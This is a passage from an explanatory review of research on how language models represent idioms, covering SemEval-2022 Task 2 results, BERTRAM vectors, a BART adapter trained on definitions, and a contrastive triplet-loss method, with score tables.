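For the further training on news text, the researchers had to search more than half a terabyte of articles to find about 220,000 English sentences containing the compounds. They conclude that there are too many idioms to give each its own entry in the vocabulary.

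### The SemEval-2022 competition

*SemEval-2022 Task 2* extended this dataset to 8,683 examples and added Galician. In the detection subtask, systems had to decide whether a compound was idiomatic in a given sentence. The score is a macro F1, here the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The representation subtask used the similarity test. The baselines use multilingual BERT, and the organisers chose each winner by its score on all the data:

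| Subtask and setting | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, expressions absent from the training data | 0.654 | 0.890 |
| Detection, up to one training example per sense | 0.865 | 0.939 |
| Similarity on idiom sentences, no training on idiom pairs | 0.226 | 0.403 |
| Similarity on idiom sentences, training on idiom pairs allowed | 0.399 | 0.428 |

The baseline loses 21 points on unseen expressions. Part of this drop may come from the input, because only the one-example baseline received the expression separately. In the 2021 experiments by Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, adding the expression as a separate input raised BERT's F1 on unseen English expressions from 0.688 to 0.821. Labelled examples still clearly help. Their best English detector scored 0.832 on unseen expressions, 0.874 with one example per sense and 0.971 with up to four. In Portuguese, the scores were 0.579, 0.778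 and 0.944.

Systems that did well when given an example of an expression often did badly on expressions they had not seen. The runner-up in the one-example setting scored 0.935 there but 0.649 on unseen expressions, slightly below the baseline. The organisers compare this to people, who can recognise that a new phrase sounds like an idiom but rely on memory for idioms they know.

Scores on the similarity test stayed much lower, even for the winners. The winner among systems trained on idiom pairs scored 0.428 on idiom sentences, 0.664 on ordinary ones and 0.665 on all the data. The combined score can exceed the other two because it also rises when a model ranks idiom pairs, whose targets are mostly high, above ordinary pairs. The score on idiom sentences alone is therefore more informative here.

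### Choosing the example sentences

Phelps won the similarity setting without idiom pairs by using BERTRAM vectors. It scored 0.442 on English idiom sentences, compared with 0.249 for the baseline, which uses random vectors. The gap overstates the benefit of the learned vectors, because Phelps used a separate BERT for each language and the baseline used the multilingual one. On the 2021 test set, random vectors in an English BERT had reached 0.395.

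Performance rose quickly up to about 15 example sentences per idiom and then flattened, with the best result at 150. The quality of the sentences also mattered. Automatic searches for "fish story" returned tall tales, literal stories about fish, and a film called *A Fish Story*. When Phelps removed film titles and misuses by hand and kept ten sentences per idiom, the English idiom score on the development data rose from 0.406 to 0.450. The score for "panda car" rose from 0.399 to 0.851, but the score for "eager beaver" fell from 0.491 to 0.352. Phelps attributes such falls to the random choice of sentences.

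Phelps, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Approaches for Idiomaticity Detection*, tested whether better vectors also help a classifier recognise unseen expressions. In English, F1 rose from 0.707 to 0.777. In Portuguese it fell from 0.680 to 0.502, and in Galician it hardly changed. The Portuguese drop probably doesn't show that the vectors did harm, because the Portuguese system trained only on Portuguese sentences, while the baseline also trained on the English ones. Trained only on Portuguese, multilingual BERT scored 0.454 and a Portuguese BERT scored 0.462, both slightly below the system with learned vectors.

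Phelps and colleagues conclude that language models encode enough related information for a classifier to infer whether a phrase is idiomatic, but don't encode idiomaticity itself. This fits the general pattern in the competition, where detection was much easier to improve than similarity.

### Teaching BART dictionary definitions

Zeng and Bhat (2022), in *Getting BART to Ride the Idiomatic Train*, studied BART, a model that learns by restoring damaged text. They sorted 129 idioms into 20 groups by meaning, such as "anger" and "death", then used an algorithm to group the idioms' averaged vectors into 20 clusters. The nearest neighbours of "see red" in BART were "see the light", "see stars" and "go down like a lead balloon", so BART's vectors seemed to reflect wording more than meaning.

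To fix this, they left BART frozen and added an adapter, a set of small trainable layers between the existing ones. They trained the adapter on idiomatic sentences from MAGPIE with either the idiom or some of the other words hidden, and on sentences that define an idiom, such as one explaining what people mean by "hit the sack". They also trained it to bring each idiom's averaged vector closer to the vector of its dictionary definition, which came from MPNet, a separate sentence-embedding model.

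They measured the clusters by homogeneity, which is 1 if every cluster contains idioms from only one group. Randomly sorting the idioms into clusters of equal size would give a score a little over 0.4, because a cluster of six or seven idioms can't be very mixed.

| Vectors | Homogeneity |
|---|---|
| BART | 0.45 |
| All of BART fine-tuned on idiomatic sentences and written definitions | 0.47 |
| Adapter trained on the same sentences and definitions | 0.45 |
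| Adapter, also pulled towards BART's vectors for the definitions | 0.47 |
| Adapter, also pulled towards MPNet's vectors for the definitions | 0.65 |
| MPNet's vectors for the definitions themselves | 0.68 |

After the full training, the nearest neighbours of "see red" were "go spare", "fly off the handle" and "do someone's head in", which all concern anger or annoyance. The vectors are still averages over the idiom's word pieces, so averaging doesn't prevent a vector from reflecting an idiom's meaning.

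BART's original vectors score close to chance, and training on tens of thousands of idiomatic sentences and written definitions barely changed that. Most of the improvement depended on MPNet's vectors, which supplied meanings from outside, so it is not evidence that BART already had them. It doesn't prove that BART lacked them either, because training a model to restore text doesn't reward any particular arrangement of its vectors, and BART could learn a definition without its averaged vectors changing to match. Part of BART's problem is also unrelated to idioms, since its vectors for the plain-language definitions scored only 0.55.

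The adapter also helped BART locate idioms. The share of sentences in which a small classifier marked exactly the right words rose from 50.8% to 76.4% with the best version. But the adapter didn't help distinguish idiomatic from literal uses, where accuracy was about 93% with or without it. Zeng and Bhat also trained a classifier on sentences with the whole expression hidden. It was 86% accurate, compared with 78% for always answering "idiomatic", so a classifier can do well without seeing the idiom.

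The method requires a definition and example sentences for every idiom, and it doesn't extend to idioms absent from the training data. Zeng and Bhat see no practical way to avoid this, because they think each idiom's meaning has to be learned separately.

The adapter also blurred the difference between senses. Zeng and Bhat (2023), in *Unified Representation for Non-compositional and Compositional Expressions*, compared literal and idiomatic uses of 235 expressions, such as "behind closed doors" in sentences about locking up valuables and about making deals. The two senses had an average cosine similarity of 0.82, probably because the adapter was trained only on idiomatic sentences. They added an attention layer that mixes BART's vector with the adapter's according to the context, and trained it to use the definition for idiomatic uses and BART's vector for literal ones. This increased the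 average cosine distance between the senses by 0.49 and kept accuracy on two ordinary language tasks within about a point of BART's. Again, all the test idioms had appeared in training.

### Training on right and wrong paraphrases

He, Scarton and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Idiomatic Representation in Multiple Languages via an Adaptive Contrastive Triplet Loss*, trained directly on the distinction that the SemEval test measures. Each training example has an anchor sentence a with the idiom, a sentence p with the correct paraphrase, and a sentence n with an incorrect one. The first two can also swap roles. The training reduces

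loss = max(0, sim(a, n) − sim(a, p) + 0.3)

If the correct paraphrase has a similarity of 0.70 and the incorrect one 0.90, the loss is 0.50. The loss is 0 when the correct paraphrase's similarity is at least 0.3 higher than the incorrect one's. The method marks each idiom in advance, treats it as a single unit, and averages the vectors in the sentence as usual.

The researchers started from a multilingual model that had already trained on millions of paraphrases. Its scores on the SemEval test changed as follows:

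| Passes through the training data | Idiom sentences | Ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.225 | 0.838 |
| 8 | 0.499 | 0.785 |
| 25 | 0.548 | 0.716 |

The final idiom score is well above the 2022 winner's 0.428, but the model got steadily worse at ordinary sentences. The method also needs experts to write the correct and incorrect paraphrases.

The starting scores show that general training on paraphrases doesn't teach a model idioms. E5 large, a model built for comparing texts, also scored much higher on ordinary sentences (0.807) than on idiom sentences (0.252). LLaMA 2 scored 0.171 on idiom sentences, but it also did badly on ordinary ones (0.486), so much of its failure may come from using a generative model's vectors for a purpose it wasn't trained for.

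He and colleagues suggest that their models learn underlying properties of idioms instead of memorising a list. The experiment can't establish this, because the competition's training data includes up to one example of each sense of the test expressions. A model could have learned "small fry" from its paraphrase without learning anything that applies to idioms outside the training data. Repeating the test without those examples would show how much of the gain carries over to new idioms.
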